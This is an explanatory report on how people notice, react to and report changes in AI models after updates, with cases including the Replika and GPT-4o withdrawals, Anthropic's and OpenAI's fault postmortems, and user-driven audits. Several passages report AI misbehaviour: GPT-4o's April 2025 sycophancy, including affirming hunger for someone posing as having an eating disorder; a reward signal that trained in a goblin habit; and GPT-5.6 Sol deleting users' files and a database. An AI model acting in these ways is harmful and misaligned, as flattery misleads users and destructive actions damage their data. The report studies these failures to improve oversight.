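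One participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice about making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator. They ignored the display, judged the chatbot by its replies, found it "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The study counts this person among the worst calibrated because the model's empathy score was negative after every message. The score may have picked up something that the text concealed, but even the researchers say the replies seemed supportive, so it isn't clear that the user was wrong rather than the score.

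Another case supports the scores. A participant whose static chart showed a mildly empathetic model changed the subject to personal finance and found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The model's empathy score, which the participant could not see, had dropped sharply at that point and stayed low, so the outdated chart was wrong. A third participant trusted the static chart and kept rating the chatbot as mildly sycophantic, although its scores strongly indicated honesty for most of the conversation.

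Independent readers could settle the matter by rating the transcripts without seeing any scores. The validation compared the scores with the strength of the instructions, not with people's judgements of whole conversations. One result doesn't depend on the scores. Over the study, people who never had a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, while people who had one did not.

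A company that built such a display would also control what it showed. Karny and colleagues warn that a provider could understate its chatbot's sycophancy and so make users trust answers they should doubt.

### Changes that compete for attention

The pulsing highlights were meant to counter change blindness, the failure to see a change when something else competes for attention. A sudden change in a scene normally draws the eye. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) lists the classic experiments, including one in which small "mudsplashes" on a picture hid a change elsewhere in it, even when the change was large and central. In a related failure, inattentional blindness, people miss things because they are busy with something else. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* describes the best-known example, in which people counting passes of a ball failed to see a man in a gorilla suit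 walk among the players. It adds that a brief change in software may also go completely unnoticed if it happens outside the user's focus.

A display meant to reveal drift can cause the same problem. In Karny and colleagues' interface, each message changed the chart, the panel and the chat at once, so even a large shift in one trait could be hard to notice. Highlighting the biggest change after each message is a reasonable response, but it favours sudden swings over slow drift. Suppose sycophancy rises by 0.05 after every message while empathy alternately rises and falls by 0.2. After twelve messages, sycophancy has risen by 0.6, but the interface has never highlighted it. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their cues covered only the latest step and suggest describing changes over the whole conversation. They also tested the chart, panel and highlights only together, so we don't know whether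 the highlights helped.

Silent updates are harder to notice than changes in a picture. In a change-blindness experiment, people see both versions within seconds of each other. Users of an updated chatbot usually no longer have the old version, so they can only compare its answer to a new question with their memory of other answers. Highlighting can't help unless the interface also tells them about the update or shows them the old version.

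### What an update notice can do

Microsoft's *Notify users about changes*, number 18 in its guidelines for designing AI products, recommends telling users about major updates so they can adjust their expectations. Its example is a fitness tracker that used to miss steps on hills and stairs. Users who learn that it has improved can start relying on it there. The guideline also warns that an update can make a system worse at some things even if it gets better overall.

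Companies often don't tell users when a system's behaviour changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Eight published release notes, but these covered new models and prices much more reliably than changes in the behaviour of existing models. Only three or four companies documented such changes (the paper gives both figures). None of the seven that also ran a chatbot disclosed exactly which version users were talking to. One model name offered to developers, "deepseek-chat", stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months.

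With a notice, the bookkeeper whose invoice tool changed without warning would have known when to give its past record less weight. Doing so after a trivial change would have misled her, so it makes sense for Microsoft to limit its advice on notices to major updates.

People seem to start afresh when they know that a model is new. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They had settled into regular ways of phrasing requests by their last conversations with GPT-3.5, but with GPT-4 their phrasing began to vary again, about as much as a newcomer's. These users had chosen to try the new model, so they may have been more curious than people whose model changes without their asking.

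A notice can also raise people's trust without giving them a reason to trust the system more. Pareek and colleagues found that just telling people about an update could help repair trust after a system failed. More detail might help. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers "update cards", which would list a new version's accuracy, its likely errors and changes in its training data. Developers who update a system every other day could hardly keep such cards current. The cards would also describe the model in general, so a doctor could not learn from them why it now gives a different answer about a particular patient.

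Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tried showing people how an updated system differed from the old one. They had 280 people help train an agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the system then offered a new version that fitted their corrections better but could be worse overall. One group got only a notice and had to accept every update. The others watched the old and new versions play side by side and chose which to keep. Some saw the two versions on the board they had just corrected, some on a random board, and some on the board where the versions' scores differed most.

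When the new version was worse overall, people who saw the most revealing board correctly rejected it 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. The researchers had told everyone that updates could make the agent worse, so a general warning was not enough. For people in the second group, the system had chosen the new version to match their corrections on the board they saw, where it often did play better, so many of them accepted an improvement they had really seen.

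The study provides little evidence about the effect of notices alone, because people in the notice group couldn't reject an update. Their agents finished with the lowest scores partly for that reason, since only about 65% of updates were improvements. The best method would also be hard to use outside a game. To find the most revealing board, the researchers had to score both versions on every board, and by then they could have told people which was better. Chatbot developers have no single score, though they could show users some questions on which the old and new versions give very different answers.

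Users may not ask for the most useful comparison. People who saw the board they had corrected rated it higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 out of 7, against 4.55 for the most revealing board), but they accepted more than half of the harmful updates.

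## How do people respond when a system they know changes?

People who don't notice an update keep using the system as they did before, which can do harm even when the new version is better.

### A better model and a worse team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. She doesn't know this, so she accepts the mistakes.

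Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right:

compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 90, but all 10 of the new model's errors are on cases the old model got right. Both models are then right on 70 cases, so compatibility is 70/80, or 0.875. If the new model's errors had fallen at random, about eight would have been on cases the old model got right, and compatibility would have been about 0.90.

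A user who had learned exactly which 80 cases to accept unchecked, and who worked out the other 20 correctly by hand, would make no mistakes with the old model. If she treated the new model the same way, she would let 10 errors through and still do by hand 20 cases that the model now gets right. The model's accuracy would have risen by 10 points, but the combined accuracy of user and model would have fallen from 100% to 90%.

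Bansal and colleagues tested whether this happens with real people. Online workers played a game in which they sorted objects into defective and not defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. The players couldn't judge the objects themselves. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if right and lost 16 cents if wrong, or use a tool that was always right and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer would also earn nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

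Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. When the update only removed errors, so that Marvin now failed only on small blue squares, players did better than they would have without it. When the update brought new errors, players did worse than those whose Marvin never improved; their results fell after the update, then levelled off as they learned the new pattern. At the game's rates, the user in the example above would earn $3.20 from 100 cases with the old model, $1.20 with the new one, and $3.60 once she had learned where the new one fails.

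Players in the game can judge Marvin's predictions only by remembering its past failures. A doctor could sometimes see that a prediction looks wrong, so she might lose less when the system changes. But she would take longer to recover, because she wouldn't find out after every patient whether the system had been right.

Ordinary training does little to prevent new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The second model always did better overall, but its compatibility with the first ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. They then changed what the training tried to minimise:

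total loss = L + λ · D

L is the usual penalty for the new model's errors, D is the same penalty counted only on cases the old model got right, and λ is the weight on D. A modest λ made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a high λ made the new model noticeably less accurate.

### New errors in newer models

Later research has focused more on the models than on their users. Much of it reports the negative flip rate, which is one minus the compatibility score, or 0.125 in the example above. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined updates to small, openly available language models. In the five updates they studied most closely, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points. On one set of programming problems, the old models had solved between 121 and 296, and each new model failed 17 to 40 of the problems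 its predecessor had solved. On a quiz question from another set, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

A system could help users by flagging the answers that an update had broken. On the larger of two sets of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence was good at identifying these answers, with discrimination scores between 0.82 and 0.85 (0.5 is guessing). On the smaller and harder set, it scored between 0.66 and 0.75. But these scores cover only questions that the researchers knew the old model had got right. On all questions together, they fell to between 0.54 and 0.63. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This produced a clear gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three cases they describe, because the old model got wrong some questions that the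 new one had learned to answer.

Developers can reduce the errors an update introduces. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that blending the old and new versions of a text classifier cut negative flips by up to a factor of three while keeping the gain in accuracy. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), tailoring updates to each user improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by about 13% on average, though gains varied widely between users. These measures need an answer that is clearly right or wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024) notes that a summary can get worse, or just different, without "flipping", and argues that a new model that can't do better should at least stay consistent with what users expect.

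An unannounced update doesn't always make people do worse. Participants in the face-recognition study by Mohanty and colleagues did better with the newer model without noticing the switch, but they had done so few rounds that they had hardly any habits for the update to disrupt.

### A companion that no longer seems the same

People who use a chatbot for company also have habits, but they are seldom looking for a right answer. Replika is an app in which people talk to an AI companion, which many treat as a friend or partner. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected that children could reach sexual content in the app. In response, the company removed erotic role play for users everywhere, and companions that used to flirt back now changed the subject. In late March, the company let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

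De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit, written in the weeks before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. People were also posting about four times as much, so the share of posts that were negative rose less, from about a quarter to 38%. That share didn't grow over the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update. Posts mentioning refunds went from 3 to 321, and posts mentioning mental health problems went from 4 to 63, which was still under 1% of the total. Two of the researchers also checked 100 posts that a program had labelled as sad. They found that 65 did express sadness, and that in 40 the user attributed it to losing the companion altogether.

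De Freitas and colleagues call the cause "identity discontinuity", the sense that the companion is no longer the same one. They tested this in two experiments with 320 and 302 users of companion apps. Participants imagined an update and rated how much they would mourn their original companion.

| Imagined update | Average mourning (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| *Experiment 1* | |
| No change | 8 |
| No change, and users can go back to the old version | 16 |
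| Companion turns cold | 51 |
| Companion turns cold, and users can go back | 39 |
| *Experiment 2* | |
| No change | 14 |
| Companion understands the user better | 21 |
| Companion can also talk to, and love, many other users at once | 40 |

Being able to go back to the earlier version helped, but people still mourned a companion that had turned cold far more than one that had stayed the same. When nothing had changed, the same offer made people mourn slightly more, perhaps because they suspected a hidden difference. When the companion understood its user better than before, participants agreed that it was more capable, but their sense that its identity had changed rose from 18 to 46. Their mourning rose much less, so people seem able to accept a different companion if the relationship survives.

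The updates were imagined, and people may be bad at predicting their own grief. The Reddit posts describe a real update, but they come from people invested enough in the app to join a forum about it.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed the old model. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. The GPT-4o that users wanted back had also changed over time. OpenAI had reversed an update in April 2025 that made it too flattering, and from September OpenAI sometimes passed emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had chosen.

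*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025), *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analyse what people posted, mostly on the social network X, about changes to AI systems they knew.

| | Posts | Period | Who sorted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naito | 150, in Japanese and English | 8–9 August 2025 | The author and GPT-5 |
| Lai | 1,482 in English, from 381 accounts | 6–14 August 2025 | Two researchers |
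| Wu | 61,846 in 38 languages, from 6,270 accounts | August 2025 to March 2026 | GPT-4o mini |

Naito found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. He attributes the gap to Japanese culture placing more weight on relationships, but he didn't test this, and different kinds of users may have posted about the subject in each language.

In Lai's sample, about 27% of posts expressed attachment and 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work. One user wrote that their companion, Rui, was "not Rui" without GPT-4o. Another ran a creative business with the model's help and called its sudden removal a huge blow. Others objected mainly to having no say: "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

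Lai argues that this loss of choice turned private disappointment into a protest about rights. Of the 31 posts that used strong words such as "forced", 16 (52%) also made claims about rights or choice, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Grief was no more common in the posts with strong words. The number of posts is small, and Lai identified both the strong words and the claims by searching for words in the same post. People angry enough to write "forced" may also be more likely to write "rights", whatever made them angry.

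People gave a similar mix of reasons in Wu's much larger collection of posts. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% the style and quality of the replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an adequate replacement (a post could count towards two). Of the posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility and 42% asked for GPT-4o to stay or return. Posting peaked around the final retirement, so two weeks' notice didn't prevent a protest, although by then people had also had six months to organise one. Wu has so far checked only how the posts were sorted by reason. On 200 posts, a human reader agreed moderately well with five AI models.

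Anyone who posts under #keep4o probably wants to keep GPT-4o, so the percentages describe what protesters said and can't show how many of ChatGPT's users objected, preferred GPT-5 or never noticed.

Many protesters said that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) by running 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An AI judge scored the 2,100 replies out of 10. Average empathy was 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a gap that chance could explain. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) and slightly worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). In a conversation with a 17-year-old who self-harmed, GPT-4o's score for recognising the danger dropped to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

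Keeman and Keeman conclude that users were wrong about what had changed. Their evidence on safety is interesting, but their finding on empathy is weaker than it seems. All three models had a median score of 9, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. No person rated the replies, and one of the researchers founded the company that makes the scoring tool. They also tested GPT-5-mini, but the model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 was GPT-5. Users may have used "empathy" to mean tone, humour or a shared history, none of which a scripted conversation with a new chatbot would contain.

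### One app, version by version

Protests like #keep4o follow changes that make the news, while app reviews also cover smaller ones. In *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, Munira and Manikonda (2026) collected 210,840 Google Play reviews, posted between May 2023 and September 2025, of Character AI, an app for talking to invented characters. They matched each review to the app version available at the time and compared each version's average rating with the previous version's.

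Ratings rose and fell from version to version, and the falls were often larger than the rises. Munira and Manikonda singled out versions whose average moved by more than 0.3 stars. A typical change between versions is about that large, so this threshold doesn't identify unusual ones. Two versions with only a hundred reviews each could also easily differ by that much by chance.

In the 53,927 reviews that gave one or two stars, people repeatedly complained about content filters, trouble logging in, adverts and paid features, slow or broken software, missing features, and characters that had become repetitive or forgetful. Phrases such as "bring back old" and "worse every update" were common. A smaller group of reviewers wrote about addiction or harm to their mental health. Reviews of the versions with big rating changes contained only slightly more angry or sad language than other reviews.

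The analysis of complaints leaves out the other three-quarters of the reviews, so it can't show whether a change did more harm than good. If 500 people complained that a stricter filter ruined their stories and 5,000 others gave the same version five stars because the filter made them feel safer, the analysis would include only the 500 complaints. The version number is also an imperfect guide to what changed. The model runs on the company's servers, so it can change without a new release of the app, and a new release may change only the adverts.

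### Loss of function or loss of the familiar

One explanation for this resistance is that the new version does something worse, and the people who use it most notice first. Sheng and Lu's broken answers show that this can happen even when a model improves on average, and some of Lai's posters complained specifically that GPT-5 was less creative. Another explanation is that people miss what they were used to and would have objected to almost any replacement. De Freitas's experiment supports this, because even a plain improvement made a companion seem like a different one.

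A blind comparison would help to show whether people who protested the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 preferred the old model's answers or objected to the change itself. Researchers could take questions that protesters had asked GPT-4o, get answers from both models and show them without names. If the protesters had no consistent preference, they were probably objecting to the change or to how OpenAI had made it. If they preferred GPT-4o's answers, the researchers could show the same pairs to people who had used neither model. If these newcomers also chose GPT-4o, that would point to a real loss. If they chose GPT-5, that would suggest the protesters missed a style they had grown used to. The test would have to include long conversations as well as single answers, since much of what people valued had built up over months.

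*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a small comparison in which seven people judged 20 pairs of texts by GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Overall they chose GPT-5 about 60% of the time, but one person chose it for only 30% of the pairs and another for 90%. When tastes vary this much, replacing a model with one that most people prefer can still be a loss for some.

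The two views also overlap. The players in Bansal's game lost money because their knowledge of Marvin was out of date, so for them losing the familiar was a loss of function. A person who has spent a year learning how to phrase requests to one model is in the same position when it changes. Time should help distinguish the effects of outdated knowledge from those of a worse model, because practice reduces only the problems caused by outdated knowledge. Measuring this would require following the same users for months after an update, but the studies of GPT-4o and Character AI looked at posts and reviews. Posting under #keep4o declined after February 2026, which could mean that people had adjusted to the new models, moved to another company's or given up.

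## Can users' reports of changed behaviour serve as evidence?

A user may report that a model "got worse" because the system changed, but also because they had bad luck, moved on to harder tasks, came to expect more, or read other people's complaints. Each of these causes should leave different evidence.

| Why the model seems worse | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The system changed | Complaints begin around a particular date, and old requests now get worse answers |
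| Bad luck | The same request often works when repeated, and about as many people have had good luck |
| Harder tasks | Old requests still work, but people now ask for longer or more complicated things |
| Higher expectations | Saved answers from the "good" period look no better than new ones |
| Other people's complaints | Reports follow a popular post and repeat its wording |

Luck alone can produce many sincere complaints that a model has got worse. Suppose a model completes 70% of tasks and never changes, and 1,000 people each give it ten tasks in the first week and ten in the second. About 150 of them will see nine or ten successes in the first week, and about 90 of those will see seven or fewer in the second. To these 90 people, the model will seem clearly worse. About 90 others will see the reverse, but they have less reason to post about it.

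A subscriber described this pattern in *Need to have serious discussion with the $200/month plan*, a post on OpenAI's forum, writing of a "honeymoon phase" after each new model, followed by a slow decline. In 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and the company denied making significant changes to its models after release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. People can also see change where there is none, as the participants in Mohanty's face-recognition study often did.

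### Three faults behind a month of complaints

In early August 2025, some users began to report that Anthropic's model Claude was giving worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the decline to three faults in the software and computers that run the models. From 5 August, the first fault sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made the fault far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of the model's requests. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others had none.

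The second fault began on 25 August and occasionally made very unlikely pieces of text likely, so an English question might get an answer with a Thai word in the middle. The third began the same week and sometimes made the software drop the most probable next word. It came and went with unrelated conditions, so the same request could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. To see why, suppose a service with 100,000 users gets about 1,000 complaints a week, give or take about 30 by chance. If a fault affects 0.8% of users and one in twenty of them complains, it adds 40 complaints, too few to stand out from the chance variation, whereas a fault that affects 16% of users adds 800.

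The company's own tests didn't reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change, which had seemed routine. The company fixed or undid the faulty changes between 2 and 12 September, though some fixes took until 18 September to reach every platform.

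Users' reports helped the engineers isolate the faults. After finding the third one in a small model, Haiku 3.5, they noticed that complaints about another model, Opus 3, matched the same fault, and they undid the change there too. They could not reproduce this fault on Sonnet 4, but undid the change anyway. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run tests continuously on its live systems. The account is Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't check all of it, but it gives dates and symptoms that customers could compare with their own records.

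The content of users' reports can matter more than their number. Suppose a company has a real fault in 10 weeks out of 100. Complaints that the model "feels worse" rise in 9 of those weeks, but also in 27 of the other 90, because of a popular post or a new release. When such complaints rise, the chance of a fault is only one in four. Reports of foreign words in English answers appear in 5 of the faulty weeks and in one of the others. These reports are rarer, but when they appear, the chance of a fault is five in six.

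### Right about the decline, wrong about the cause

In spring 2026, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identifies three causes, all changes to the product around the model.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten long waits | 4 March to 7 April | The agent seemed less intelligent |
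| A fault that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to keep its text short | 16 to 20 April | Scores on one test fell by 3% |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off, which Anthropic had explained in a notice inside the product. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, but users didn't think the shorter waits were worth it. The second was a mistake that passed several code reviews and tests. Two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce, and they took more than a week to find the cause. The third had passed weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found the damage only when it ran a broader set of tests.

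A fall of three percentage points is too small for any one person to notice. The careful user in the earlier example, who needed nearly 80 answers to detect a drop from 90% to 80%, would need about 700 to detect a drop to 87%. Thousands of users could detect it, but only if somebody combined their counts.

Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* reports that users suspected Anthropic of saving money. The company gave other reasons and maintained that the models had not got worse. By that account, people who complained that "the model" had declined were right that their results had got worse but wrong about the cause. Some of them had stopped believing the company by then. Fortune (2026) quotes users who felt "gaslit" by its responses, including one who thanked the company for its explanation but doubted that it had fixed everything. Several had cancelled their subscriptions, so they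 could no longer report on how the product was behaving.

Sometimes investigators find no single fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team responded to complaints that its coding agent had got worse, although the team's own usage and main product figures showed nothing wrong. Everyone at OpenAI switched to the set-up that customers had. The team removed more than 60 internal settings that could have caused trouble, began linking each report to the exact hardware that produced the answer, and sorted through more than 100 reports a day.

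The team found several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they retired it. A bug had made the agent switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. But people had also begun to connect Codex to more outside tools, and more of their sessions grew so long that the agent had to summarise the conversation and start again from the summary, which made it less accurate each time. This only partly supports the "harder tasks" explanation, because the team also found that it could improve the summaries. Clean test results also don't rule out a larger fault, since Anthropic's tests had missed three.

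The Codex team also studied which users stopped coming back, and compared this with the hardware, version and time of day. This is a useful check on complaints because it includes people who leave without complaining, but it can't show why they left.

### Strange words and deleted files

A vague complaint can still lead investigators to a measurable change in behaviour. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check its verbal habits. A safety researcher asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

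The increase in ChatGPT's mentions of goblins did not seem alarming at first, but it grew with later models. Investigators then found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, nearly 80 times as many as other responses. One of the reward signals used to train this personality had favoured answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the habit had spread to the model's other answers. Users could not have known the cause, but counting a word is much easier than measuring overfamiliarity.

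Frequency matters less when the failure is severe. In July 2026 two users wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted nearly all the files on a Mac and an entire company database. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) cautioned that there was no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault. This is a fair caution about frequency, but one well-documented case is enough to show that the failure can happen, and a developer doesn't need to know how often it does before looking for the cause.

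OpenAI investigated the deletions and found that they usually occurred when users had given the agent full access to their computers without isolating it from their files, according to the Romanian news site HotNews.ro in *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*. The model tried to redefine the setting that points to the user's home folder, and deleted the folder by mistake. A few hours before he lost the database, Bruno Lemos had been defending the model and blaming the first user's set-up. Both the model and the set-up contributed, so a report that left out the set-up would have been much less useful.

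Staff can be mistaken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* quotes an OpenAI employee who had "never seen anything like this occur", although the company's safety document for the model described a comparable case.

### An update that people liked

The cases so far involve changes that users disliked, but users can also like a harmful change, as they did with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

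OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Before launch, it had three kinds of evidence:

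| Evidence | What it indicated |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good results, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI overruled the testers because the tests and the trial looked good. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see the problem clearly from early usage and feedback. That night it changed the model's instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

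Trial users and the people who complained after launch judged the same model in different ways. A trial combines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use, and a flattering answer can do well on all of them. After launch, people used the model for days and showed one another what it had written. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

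OpenAI promised to let problems of behaviour or personality block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the trial looked good. It added sycophancy to its pre-launch tests and planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, because it had not announced this one in advance. Taking testers' impressions more seriously seems right after this case. But OpenAI doesn't mention in its account how often testers had misgivings about updates that turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to know how well their impressions predict real problems.

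### Why people rate flattery highly

Experiments support OpenAI's explanation that ratings can reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that looked only at ratings would have chosen the flattering version.

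*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar preference in three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them and considered those chatbots unbiased, but considered chatbots that challenged them highly biased. So even asking users directly about bias would have produced the wrong answer. Short conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and made people more certain of them.

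Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested 224 people and found that agreeing with users raised their trust when the chatbot was otherwise not very friendly. When it was already friendly, agreeing made it seem less authentic and lowered trust. This may help explain why so many people complained about GPT-4o, which already had a warm manner, once its flattery became obvious. Flattery that people don't notice is probably more dangerous, because nobody will report it.

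People also object to harmless changes. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, an imagined update that only made a companion understand its user better still made the companion seem like a different one. Complaints therefore reflect how much people mind a change, which is a poor guide to how much harm it does. A developer who receives no complaints about a warmer, more agreeable version has learned very little about its safety.

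### Ordinary users as auditors

Some users test the system themselves as well as complaining. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a person who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked GPT-4o for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and received them. This person probably didn't give the answer a thumbs-up, but someone who really had the disorder might have.

Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) call this kind of testing *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*. They argue that ordinary users can find harmful behaviour that formal audits miss, even without understanding the algorithm, because some problems appear only in everyday use. In 2020, for example, Twitter users suspected that the site's automatic cropping of pictures favoured white faces. They posted long pictures with a black face at one end and a white face at the other, and compared what the site showed. Twitter's own study later found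 a fairly small bias in the same direction, a 4% difference from equal treatment. The users had found a real problem, but the most striking examples had spread furthest and made it look bigger than it was.

In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), DeVos and colleagues used interviews, diaries and workshops to study how people search for problems in algorithmic systems. People's own experiences of bias strongly influenced where they looked and how they interpreted what they found, and discussing it with others helped them make sense of it. A varied group of users will therefore try things that no test team would think of, but problems that affect people who rarely take part in user audits may go unreported for a long time.

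These audits mostly test for problems in the current system. Showing that its behaviour has changed also requires a result from before the change, and few users save their old requests and answers.

### Who reports, and what makes a report usable

Reports from users can reveal failures that monitoring misses. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 36 public incidents involving AI and other automated systems, and judged 53% to be "silent", meaning they came to light only through an audit, a user's complaint or a manual review. The figure combines all three, so it doesn't show how many incidents users' complaints uncovered. Incidents also become public partly because somebody discovered and publicised them, so the collection can't show how common silent failures are in general.

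People who report changed behaviour are not representative of all users, a limitation Munira and Manikonda acknowledge in the app reviews they studied. Heavy users of coding agents notice small declines, know where to post about them and have a subscription they can cancel. People who use a chatbot now and then may not notice any change, and those who enjoy being flattered have no reason to complain about it.

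Most products now let users send complaints, for example through a thumbs-down button or the feedback command in Claude Code and Codex. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which Bajaj credits with more than 600 incidents, are better suited to harms that have already happened than to a suspected decline. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard flaw reports for AI systems, modelled on how security researchers report software flaws, and legal protection for people who investigate in good faith.

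A thumbs-down says only that one person disliked one answer. An engineer can do much more with a report that includes the following:

- **The date and time**, which can be matched with the company's record of changes. Anthropic had three faults running at once and no clear way to connect the complaints with each of its recent changes.
- **The version and set-up**, including the app, the model, the settings and any connected tools. Without these, the Codex team could not have separated hardware faults from complicated set-ups.
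- **The exact input and output**, which engineers may be unable to see unless the user submits them.
- **Several runs of the same request**, with a count of how many failed, and an earlier result if there is one.

Repeating a failed request helps a user tell a change in the model from bad luck. If a kind of request normally fails one time in five, a single failure is little evidence of a change. But if a user repeats the failed request four times, bad luck would make all four runs fail only about once in 600 such tests. The first failure shouldn't count, because it is the reason she chose that request. The test also assumes that this request used to succeed about as often as others of its kind. If it was always too hard for the model, four more failures show nothing new, so a record of the same request working last month is better evidence of a change than any number of new runs.

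Reports are also more useful when someone responds to them. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, several people said the model had been excellent in its first days and then declined. Someone thanked them in a reply and said a recent fix had addressed the issue. One user asked when the fix was made, because without a date they couldn't tell whether their bad experience came before or after it.

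## When should a change in behaviour trigger action by developers or regulators?

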